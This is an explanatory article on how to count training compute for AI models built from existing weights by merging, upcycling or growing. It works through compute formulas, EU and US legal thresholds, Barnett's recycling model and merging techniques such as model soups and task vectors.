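# Counting training compute for merged, upcycled and grown AI models

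## What is training compute, and what does a model inherit from its parents?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models across years and companies, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use it to decide which models some of their rules cover. The number is fairly easy to estimate for a model trained from scratch. It is less clear what the number refers to when a developer builds a model out of existing ones, because the new work may take almost no compute while the earlier training took a great deal, and both contributed to the same set of weights.

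Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a quantity of operations, whereas speed is given in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of such counts in regulation, illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

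### Where the operations come from

A language model is a neural network, which is essentially a long series of matrix multiplications with simple steps in between. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token.

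Running a model means doing a forward pass, the calculation from input to prediction. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token and 2ND FLOP to process D tokens.

Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. This takes two multiply-and-add steps per weight: one carries the error signal back to the layer below, and the other works out the gradient, the direction in which that weight itself should move. So the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP per weight per token, twice the forward pass. The program also has to adjust the weights, but it does so once per large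 batch of tokens, and the cost per token is negligible. The sum is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large dense transformers, with P in place of N.

Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 33,000 A100-weeks at full speed. Chips do not reach full speed in practice. At half speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, ten thousand A100s would need nearly seven weeks. Running the finished model takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it would have to process 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

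D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Another example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A model with 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

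The formula leaves out some of the work in the attention blocks, where the network compares each token with others in the text. This work uses no weights and grows with the length of the text. As a share of the work the formula does count, it is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the network's width (how many numbers represent one token inside the network). With a context of 8,192 tokens and a width of 8,192, it is about 8%. The Commission's footnote uses the parameter count instead of the width, which looks like a mistake, since practically any language model would pass the footnote's test as written.

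A second way to calculate training compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can do this for its own runs using its logs, but for a model that somebody else trained, both methods depend on what that developer has published.

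### Mixtures of experts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts (MoE) rather than a dense architecture. An MoE replaces each feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. The formula should therefore use the number of active parameters, those the model uses for one token, rather than the total.

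Suppose a dense model has 7 billion parameters, 5 billion of them in its feed-forward blocks. Give it eight experts in place of each block, with the router choosing two. The total is now 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 billion parameters, but only 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 billion are active. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Somebody who put the total into the formula would get 2.5 × 10^23, three and a half times too much. (The Commission does define P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula for dense models only.)

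### Loss, and why compute tracks capability at all

During training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity undoes the logarithm, so here it is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes training such a compressor as the source of the intelligence that other techniques then harness. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure is limited because it describes the model after pretraining,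 the long first stage on general text, and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code or solve science problems.

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training compute grows. For models of one design, trained on similar data with a sensible balance of parameters and tokens, the curve is smooth and roughly follows L = E + a × C^(−b), where E is a floor that no amount of training removes and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The exponent b is small, so each further step down in loss takes a multiple of the previous compute, which is why people in this field talk in powers of ten. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and Heim and Koessler rest much of their case for regulating by compute on this link between compute, loss and capability. The link is loose, because better methods and better data shift the whole curve. Cotra,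 Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 models that OpenAI had measured on text from its own codebase, and found the logarithm of perplexity falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Steady growth in spending would not produce such a jump on a fixed curve. More compute, better methods or more code in the training data could each have contributed. The curves also describe models that start from random weights, which merged, upcycled and grown models do not.

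### Three ways to start from existing weights

Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models by arithmetic. The simplest method averages the weights that occupy the same position in each model. Merging involves no gradient training, so it doesn't require a long series of forward and backward passes.

Sparse upcycling turns a trained dense model into an MoE by copying its feed-forward blocks to make the experts. The copies start out identical and diverge as the developer trains the new model further.

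Growing a model means starting a deeper or wider network from the weights of a smaller trained one, for example by repeating some of its layers. Here too, the new network is then trained further, and each token takes more compute than before because the network is larger.

In all three cases the older models are the parents of the new one. The compute that went into them before the new model began is its inherited compute, and any compute its developer uses afterwards is new compute. A model's history can then be drawn as a family tree that shows the compute used at each step. The invented example below begins with the 70-billion-parameter model from above. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of data.

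```
random weights
  |
  |  pretraining, 15 trillion tokens             6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
  v
Base
  |
  |-- fine-tuning on code, 10 billion tokens     4.2 × 10^21 FLOP --> Coder
  |
  `-- fine-tuning on maths, 20 billion tokens    8.4 × 10^21 FLOP --> Solver

Coder + Solver
  |
  |  averaging the weights                       1.4 × 10^11 FLOP
  v
Merged
```

The first three compute figures come from 6ND. The last counts one addition and one multiplication for each of 70 billion pairs of weights, which is the same compute the model needs to process a single token. Adding up the steps in the tree, with Base counted once, gives a cumulative compute of about 6.31 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from the first step. Adding Coder's full history to Solver's full history would count Base twice and give 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

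For the other two methods, the compute for each step depends on the size of the model being trained at that step. If the 7-billion-parameter dense model from the earlier example trained on 2 trillion tokens, it used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If its developer then upcycled it to the MoE with 12 billion active parameters and trained that on 300 billion tokens, the second step used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds 10^23 even though neither step does on its own.

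### The lines that laws draw

A model's total training compute can affect its provider's legal duties in the EU, which uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind developers but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. Under the guidelines, a model above this threshold that can generate language, or images or video from text, should normally count as a general-purpose AI model, which brings documentation and copyright duties. The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious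 incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses this threshold to define a "frontier model", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier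 AI Models*. The EU and both states count more than the last training run, but their rules differ in detail.

None of these numbers marks a natural boundary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do so without a new law. The American threshold, by contrast, can miss frontier models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages, and some of those models were at the frontier.

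In the invented tree, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the method of counting. Base, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is well above the EU's lower threshold and somewhat below the upper one, which it would have reached with about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Merged is below the upper threshold if Base counts once and above it if Base counts twice. If only the last step counts, Merged took 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a second of an A100's peak output, and is below every threshold by a factor of at least several hundred billion. Yet it may well write code and solve problems about as well as its parents, which nobody could have trained from random weights with the same methods using much less than 10^24 FLOP.

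Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a hard measure to game because, if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same, a developer who uses less compute will generally end up with a less capable model. That condition fails when a developer starts from trained weights. The developer of Merged used almost no compute and gave up little or no capability. Their advice to count the main pretraining run is not much help here, since Merged never had one of its own. But adding up all the compute in the tree can also mislead. If Coder and Solver had come from two separate base models, each trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be twice as large, but there would be little reason to expect their average to perform like a model trained with twice the compute.

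## In what ways can inherited compute be counted?

A budget, a database or a legal threshold needs one number for each model, and a family tree offers several. To keep them apart, write c(M) for the new compute of a model M, which is the whole training run if M started from random weights. There are then five ways to arrive at a total for M:

1. New compute only, which is c(M).
2. The plain sum: c(M) plus the plain sum of each parent, and so on back to random weights.
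3. The sum with shared ancestors counted once: list all the models in the tree, M included, enter each one only once, and add up their c.
4. The costliest parent plus new compute: c(M) plus the total of whichever parent has the highest total by this same rule.
5. The from-scratch equivalent: the compute that would train a model of the same design from random weights to the same performance as M.

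Good records are enough to calculate every total on this list except the from-scratch equivalent, which requires experiments. If every model in the tree has at most one parent, as with most upcycled and grown models, the plain sum, the sum with shared ancestors counted once, and the total using only the highest-compute parent are equal. Merging gives a model more than one parent, which makes the totals differ.

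This example also starts from the 70-billion-parameter Base, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. The two fine-tunes use more compute this time, 10^23 FLOP each (about 240 billion tokens for a model of this size), and a developer averages the resulting models. Each fine-tuned model has a full history of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Count | Total for the merged model, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
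| New compute only | 1.4 × 10^11 | No |
| Costliest parent plus new compute | 6.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Shared ancestors counted once | 6.3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^23 = 6.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Plain sum | 2 × 6.4 × 10^24 = 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |
| From-scratch equivalent | Depends on tests | Depends on tests |

### Money, work and capability

New compute is what the last developer paid for, so it is the right number for a budget or an electricity bill. It also indicates how hard the last step would be to repeat for someone who already has the parent models. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, includes only notable models "involving a new training run" when it forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds, so the merged model above would not be counted.

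The amount of new compute depends on where one starts counting. If one team ran both fine-tunes and then the merge, it could reasonably report 2 × 10^23 FLOP for the project, which is above the EU's lower threshold, instead of 1.4 × 10^11. *MeMo* (2026), a paper on storing documents in a model's weights, counts in this way. It fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on two sets of about 640,000 question-and-answer pairs and merged the results. It put the "cumulative compute" of this route at about 48 GPU-hours, against 72 for retraining on everything when the second set arrives. Neither figure includes the training of Qwen2.5 itself. That is fair for comparing the two routes, since both start from the same weights, but it shows that "cumulative" in a paper need not mean what it means in the AI Act. Merging used a third less compute than retraining, but the merged model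 trailed the retrained one by 11% or 19%, depending on which larger model consulted it.

Leaving out a shared parent's compute changes the ratio between two runs but not which one used more. If pretraining took 100 units of compute and two later runs took 1 and 3, the totals differ by 2% and the new compute differs by a factor of three. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows its results both ways, against all training compute and with the shared pretraining subtracted.

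Physical work is the sum with shared ancestors counted once. It measures how many operations went into a set of weights, and how many it would take to rebuild them from scratch by the same route. The plain sum gives the same answer only when the parents have no ancestor in common. Otherwise it counts some operations more than once. The plain sum is useful only as an upper bound, when an auditor has the parents' published totals but can't tell whether they overlap.

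The ceiling can be far above the compute actually used. Suppose developers merge models over four rounds, each time averaging two models from the round before, and every line of descent goes back to Base. The final model has 16 lines of descent, so the plain sum is at least 16 × 6.3 × 10^24 = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. That also exceeds the American threshold, although the only training after Base was some fine-tuning. Researchers face the same problem when they report their own compute. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) studies language models that reuse their layers in a loop, and some of its runs continue from a shared earlier stretch of training. Its tables list both the hours for each full recipe and the new hours, and include a warning that adding up the full-recipe column would count the shared stretches twice.

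Regulators mostly care about capability. Recent laws use both development cost and compute as stand-ins for it, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear accounting rules could open loopholes. The from-scratch equivalent is the count meant to track capability directly. The costliest-parent total is an easily computed approximation to it, based on a guess that a merged model is about as capable as the parent that took the most compute and gains little from the others. In the invented case, the guess makes almost no difference. But if a developer averages a hundred fine-tunes of Base instead of two, the costliest-parent total is still 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while the physical work comes to 1.63 × 10^25 FLOP.

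The pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler favour is simpler still, and it avoids the need to measure again after each fine-tune. According to a piece Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, so this count left out little at the time. Epoch AI and its co-authors argue that pretraining compute has since become a weaker guide to capability, because developers rely more on synthetic data, reasoning training and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

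### The compute causal graph

Counting a shared ancestor once follows from a definition of training compute in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Aguirre argues for hard caps on AI computation, for example 10^27 FLOP of training, and such caps need a total that developers cannot shrink by splitting the work into steps. Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of a single model output as the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed that output. A model's training compute is then the total compute in the causal graph of its network.

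The graph is a set, so it contains each computation at most once. The merged model's graph is the union of the two fine-tunes' histories plus the averaging step. The size of that union is the sum of the two histories' sizes minus their overlap, so the total is 6.4 + 6.4 − 6.3 = 6.5, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

The graph includes data as well as weights. If some of a model's training data came from another model, the other model's training compute counts too, because Aguirre applies the definition recursively. In one of Aguirre's examples, the training compute of a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its data. The recursion stops where a human has made a significant change to the input. Without a stopping rule like this, any model trained on recent web pages would inherit a good part of the AI industry's compute, since so much online text now comes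 from models. Someone still has to decide which changes are significant.

Aguirre leaves out trial models that a developer discarded on the basis of human judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of large AI developers, also excludes discarded branches, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. These exclusions are awkward to apply to merging. Suppose a program tries a thousand blends of Coder and Solver, scores each on a test and keeps the best. A different score could have led to a different winner, so by Aguirre's definition the rejected blends and the tests seem to belong in the graph. They would not belong if a person had looked at the scores and chosen the winner. Testing all thousand blends on a million tokens each would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible next to Base's compute but a billion times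 the compute of the averaging itself.

The causal graph measures work, though, and work can be useless. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, prove that one can widen a network by copying its units and rescaling the weights, and then choose the training settings so that the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one after every training step. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the cost per token. A developer who continued training such a network would use four times the compute of somebody training the original, and would end up with identical outputs. (In practice Ma and colleagues add a little noise to the copies so that they can diverge and put the extra capacity to use.)

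### Barnett's model of recycling

If the aim is to track capability, one has to ask how much of the inherited compute is still worth something. Matthew Barnett set out a simple model of this in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). Barnett calls the from-scratch equivalent "adjusted compute" and writes it A. Imagine a developer who trains a new flagship model every year with the help of the last one, and whose compute budget C grows by a factor of r each time:

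C_n = r × C_(n−1)

A_1 = C_1

A_n = C_n + α × A_(n−1)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old model's adjusted compute that the new model's training does not have to repeat. Barnett wrote this version for "kickstarting", in which the old model acts as a teacher early in the new model's training but the new model does not inherit its weights. The same algebra applies when the new model does inherit them.

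The benefit of recycling is the ratio A/C. Call it x_n in round n. Dividing the last equation by C_n gives

x_n = 1 + (α/r) × x_(n−1), with x_1 = 1.

Written out, that is 1 + α/r + (α/r)^2 + … , a geometric series, and when α is smaller than r it converges to

A/C = 1 / (1 − α/r) = r / (r − α).

For perfect re-use (α = 1) and compute that grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, the formula gives 4.2/3.2 = 1.31, and Barnett's table has 1.3. The gain is small even with perfect re-use because, at that growth rate, all the earlier runs together use less than a third as much compute as the current one. Most of the gain arrives by the second round, when the ratio is 1.24, and in the third it is 1.29. The table's slowest growth rate, a factor of 1.3 a year, is the rate at which hardware improves if spending stays level. At that rate the formula gives 4.3 and the table has 4.1, probably because the printed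 growth rate is rounded (1.32 would give 4.1).

α is closely related to re-use efficiency, which is the from-scratch equivalent minus the new compute, divided by the inherited compute. The two agree the first time a developer re-uses a model. After that Barnett divides by the parent's adjusted compute, which is a slightly different thing from the compute that went into it. With r = 4.2 and α = 0.5, re-use efficiency settles at 0.43.

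Re-use efficiency could also exceed 1. Suppose a model with one billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A four-billion-parameter model trained from scratch might reach the same loss with only 60 billion tokens, because larger models tend to learn more from each token, but its training would take 1.44 × 10^21 FLOP. If a developer grows the small model into the large one without losing anything, and the grown model then learns as fast as the one trained from scratch, the inherited 6 × 10^20 FLOP replace 1.44 × 10^21 FLOP, for a re-use efficiency of 2.4. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible for growth, where the parent is smaller and takes less compute to train than the child.

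Barnett's second model deals with passing on the weights themselves. Weights fit the architecture they came from, so a developer who keeps them also keeps some old design choices, and these may learn more slowly than newer ones. Let P be algorithmic efficiency, a multiplier on compute that grows by a factor of g each round, and let β be the fraction of it that a developer tied to old weights can exploit. Then

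A_n = β × P_n × C_n + A_(n−1).

The alternative is to start afresh with the latest methods, which gives P_n × C_n. Write s for r × g, the growth of effective compute per round, and y_n for the recycled model's adjusted compute as a fraction of what the fresh start would give. Then y_n = β + y_(n−1)/s. Recycling beats starting afresh only if β is greater than 1 − 1/s, and this threshold is the same in every round. In the text Barnett uses growth of 2.3 times a year for compute and 2.5 times for algorithms, so s is 5.75 and the developer must keep at least 83% of current efficiency. At β = 0.5 the recycled model has a third less adjusted compute than a fresh one at the first attempt, and the gap widens in later rounds. At β = 1, y_n never exceeds 1.21. Barnett concludes that re-using weights has a modest benefit or is counterproductive in almost all cases.

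That discount seems too steep for these methods. The equation applies β to all of P, so it discounts new compute even in a year with no algorithmic progress. β is also probably high when the old and new designs are similar, as they are in upcycling and growth, which keep the parent's transformer blocks and mostly change their number or size.

### Is the benefit still modest?

The case for "modest" depends on training compute growing fast, and by the usual measures it still does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI gives a factor of 4.4 a year for AI models in general since 2010. Assuming perfect re-use, Barnett's formula gives the following limits for these two trends and two slower ones from the same dashboard.

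| What grows | Growth per year | Largest possible A/C |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 1.25 |
| Training compute, AI models since 2010 | 4.4 | 1.29 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 3.0 |

Algorithmic progress lowers the limit further, because old compute loses value as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year on top of fivefold growth in compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the limit is 1.07.

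But r describes one developer's successive runs, which needn't follow the trend line. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its 2026 models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, while the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. A developer whose training compute only doubles each round could get a ratio of 2. If its compute stayed flat, perfect re-use could add another full run's worth each time, without limit. Growth could also slow across the field. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects the field to reach that length around 2027. Removing the 1.4 factor from the fivefold growth raises the limit to about 1.4.

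The length of a round matters more than any of this. Barnett assumes one round a year. If compute grows fivefold annually, a developer who builds on the last model every six months has an r of 2.24 and a limit of 1.8. Building on it every three months gives an r of 1.5 and a limit of 3. These figures assume that almost nothing is lost in any handover, which becomes less plausible as the number of handovers grows.

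The claim fails for a developer who gets the parent free. In Barnett's model, the parent is always the developer's own previous, smaller run. If a developer with a budget of C instead downloads open weights that took H to train, then A = C + αH, and the ratio A/C is 1 + αH/C, which grows without limit as H/C grows. A developer who has 10^23 FLOP and starts from Base, at 6.3 × 10^24, gets a ratio of 64 with perfect re-use, and 7.3 if only a tenth of the inherited compute is useful. The free parent still doesn't carry this developer far past Base, because α is at most 1 and A therefore cannot exceed 6.4 × 10^24. So Barnett's conclusion holds up reasonably well for the question Barnett asked, which was whether recycling would speed up the frontier. But it does not estimate what a small developer can reach, which is what matters for thresholds applied to one model at a time.

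### Measuring a from-scratch equivalent

To put a number on A or α, one has to compare the model with others trained from random weights. The usual way of doing this comes from a paper about something else. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or letting a model use a calculator, and they converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain":

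1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement. C should be the least compute that can reach p.
2. Measure the performance p* of the model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C' that would reach p* without the improvement, again with optimal training.
4. The gain is C'/C.

For a merge, the merging is the improvement and C is the compute behind a parent, so a merge of the two fine-tunes with a gain of 1.1 has a from-scratch equivalent of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Barnett's ratio instead divides by new compute. For a merge, this gives a correct but uninformative value of roughly 5 × 10^13.

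The third step is the hard one. Nobody is going to train a comparison model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so researchers fit a curve to smaller runs and extend it. The curve is so flat that small errors in performance become large errors in compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat loss as proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, an exponent they take from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. On that curve, a 1% lower loss takes about 7% more compute, and they put the ordinary scatter in the loss at around 1%. Including the floor E, which they leave out, makes the error in compute larger. If half the measured loss is floor, the same 1% corresponds to about 14% more compute. Ignoring the floor, the merged model's loss would have to be nearly 7% below Base's for the model to count as more than 10^25 FLOP.

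A bigger problem is that the answer depends on the test. Google made Minerva by training its language model PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using about a tenth of PaLM's pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate Minerva's compute-equivalent gain at 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at 5 on GSM8k, a set of school word problems. They think some of their highest estimates are implausible and suspect the fitted curve is at fault. But the gap also appears when the models' scores are compared directly, without the curve. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which took about 67 times as much compute to train. On GSM8k, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain there is below 9. If fine-tuning did the same for Base, its from-scratch equivalent would be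 about 3 × 10^25 FLOP judged by GSM8k and over 4 × 10^26 judged by MATH.

Loss on general text leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which can be large, though it seems a more neutral measure. Anthropic's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scores of 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Measured by loss, o3 is equivalent to hardly any more compute than GPT-4o, but measured by the index, it is equivalent to much more. o3 also scores higher than GPT-4.5, which has a score of 137 despite a clearly lower loss of 0.876. An index of this kind avoids relying on a single benchmark, though someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds one by fitting model capabilities and benchmark difficulties to a single scale, so that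 models can be compared even if they never took the same tests.

The equivalent also depends on how good the from-scratch recipe is. A poor baseline makes any model compared with it look better, which is why Davidson and colleagues insist on optimal training. PaLM's general training data was poorly suited to competition mathematics, and if the comparison model had also read those scientific papers from the start, much of Minerva's advantage would presumably have disappeared. Recipes also improve over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes later training stages, gives roughly 16- to 60-fold. Suppose a merge is equivalent to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the methods of one year. Two years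 later, the same unchanged model is equivalent to 7 × 10^23 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 2.5 × 10^22 if it falls 16-fold, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

An exchange rate measured on small models also cannot be applied to large ones, because the rate can change with scale. For example, the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale.

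Pistillo and Villalobos still want to use from-scratch equivalents in law, but they avoid measuring them for each model by setting a standard adjustment in advance. They would leave the model's compute count unchanged and lower the threshold by the compute that the technique typically saves. For models grown from smaller ones, they suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. A regulator could apply this without testing any models. However, every grown model would get the same adjustment regardless of how much it had gained from its parent, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the savings they rely on come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

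## How does merging models work, and what compute does it use?

Since merging is only arithmetic on stored weights, most of the compute in a merging project goes into testing candidate models. The amount depends on how many settings the developer has to choose and how it chooses them.

### Averaging checkpoints of one run

The simplest merge combines several checkpoints from a single training run. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. If the developer saves a checkpoint every s steps, the average of the latest n checkpoints at step t is

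θ_avg = (θ_t + θ_(t−s) + … + θ_(t−(n−1)s)) / n.

*Extra-Merge* (2026) compared ways to weight checkpoints in language-model pretraining, including giving recent ones more weight, and found that equal weights gave the lowest and steadiest loss.

Averaging checkpoints helps because it has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. While the rate is high, the weights keep jumping around a low point in the loss, so every checkpoint contains some noise. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of training, which is called decay or annealing, so that the weights settle. If u_1, u_2 and u_3 are the changes between four successive checkpoints, the average of the four is the oldest checkpoint plus ¾u_1 + ½u_2 + ¼u_3. Later changes count for less, much as they would if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. The match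 is approximate because a run with a falling rate would have visited different points and made different changes. *WSM* (2025) uses this link to convert a decay schedule into the weight each checkpoint gets in the average.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the idea by splitting a run into two branches. One kept a constant learning rate, the other annealed it, and each trained for another 250 billion tokens. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints beat the annealed model early on and roughly matched it later. Averaging can save a good deal of compute, because a developer would otherwise need a separate annealing branch to judge a half-trained model. For the 70-billion-parameter Base, a branch of 250 billion tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP, whereas averaging ten checkpoints takes about 7 × 10^11.

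*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia averaged checkpoints throughout a training run of 25 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the developers averaged over three window lengths and took the best result. The base model they chose was an average over 500 billion tokens of training. The advantage over single checkpoints shrank once the learning rate began to fall. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports several averages made after annealing, and the model's developers did not regard merging as a decisive source of extra capability. Averaging therefore seems to be mostly a substitute for learning-rate decay and to add little on top of it.

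The parent models here are successive checkpoints from one training run, so counting their shared training compute once gives a total equal to the compute of that run.

### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune the same base many times with different settings, keep the best result and throw the others away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the results instead:

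θ_soup = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_k) / k.

In one of its main experiments, "Model soups" took CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and fine-tuned it 72 times to classify photographs, varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings at random. The "uniform soup" averages the weights of all 72 models. The "greedy soup" starts with the model that does best on held-out images and tries adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the accuracy of the average does not fall. This excludes models that would make the average less accurate, such as those whose weights moved too far from the rest because of a high learning rate. Building the greedy soup takes about 140 tests, one for each model and one for each trial average.

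A model soup takes no more compute to run than one of the models merged into it. An ensemble, the usual alternative, runs all k models on every input and averages their outputs, which takes k times as much compute.

Making the soup needs no training beyond the fine-tunes the developer would have run anyway, but fine-tunes that would have been discarded are now part of the final model's training history. If each of the 72 fine-tunes took 1% of the base model's compute, averaging them all instead of keeping the best raises the cumulative compute from 1.01 to 1.72 times the base. The extra compute doesn't necessarily improve the model. In the CLIP experiment, the uniform soup was slightly less accurate on the standard test than the best single model.

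### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, work with the changes that fine-tuning makes rather than with whole models. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the base it came from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

The developer adds the vectors together, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ and adds the result to the base:

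θ_new = θ_base + λ × (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_k).

When λ = 1/k, this is the ordinary average of the k models. A larger λ preserves more of each change but risks moving the merged model too far from the base. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on held-out data.

Here is the calculation for a base with five weights and two fine-tunes, again named Coder and Solver. All the numbers are invented.

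| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Coder's task vector | +0.40 | −0.01 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Solver's task vector | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Sum of the vectors | +0.60 | +0.29 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 (plain average) | 0.80 | −0.055 | 0.95 | 0.24 | −0.385 |

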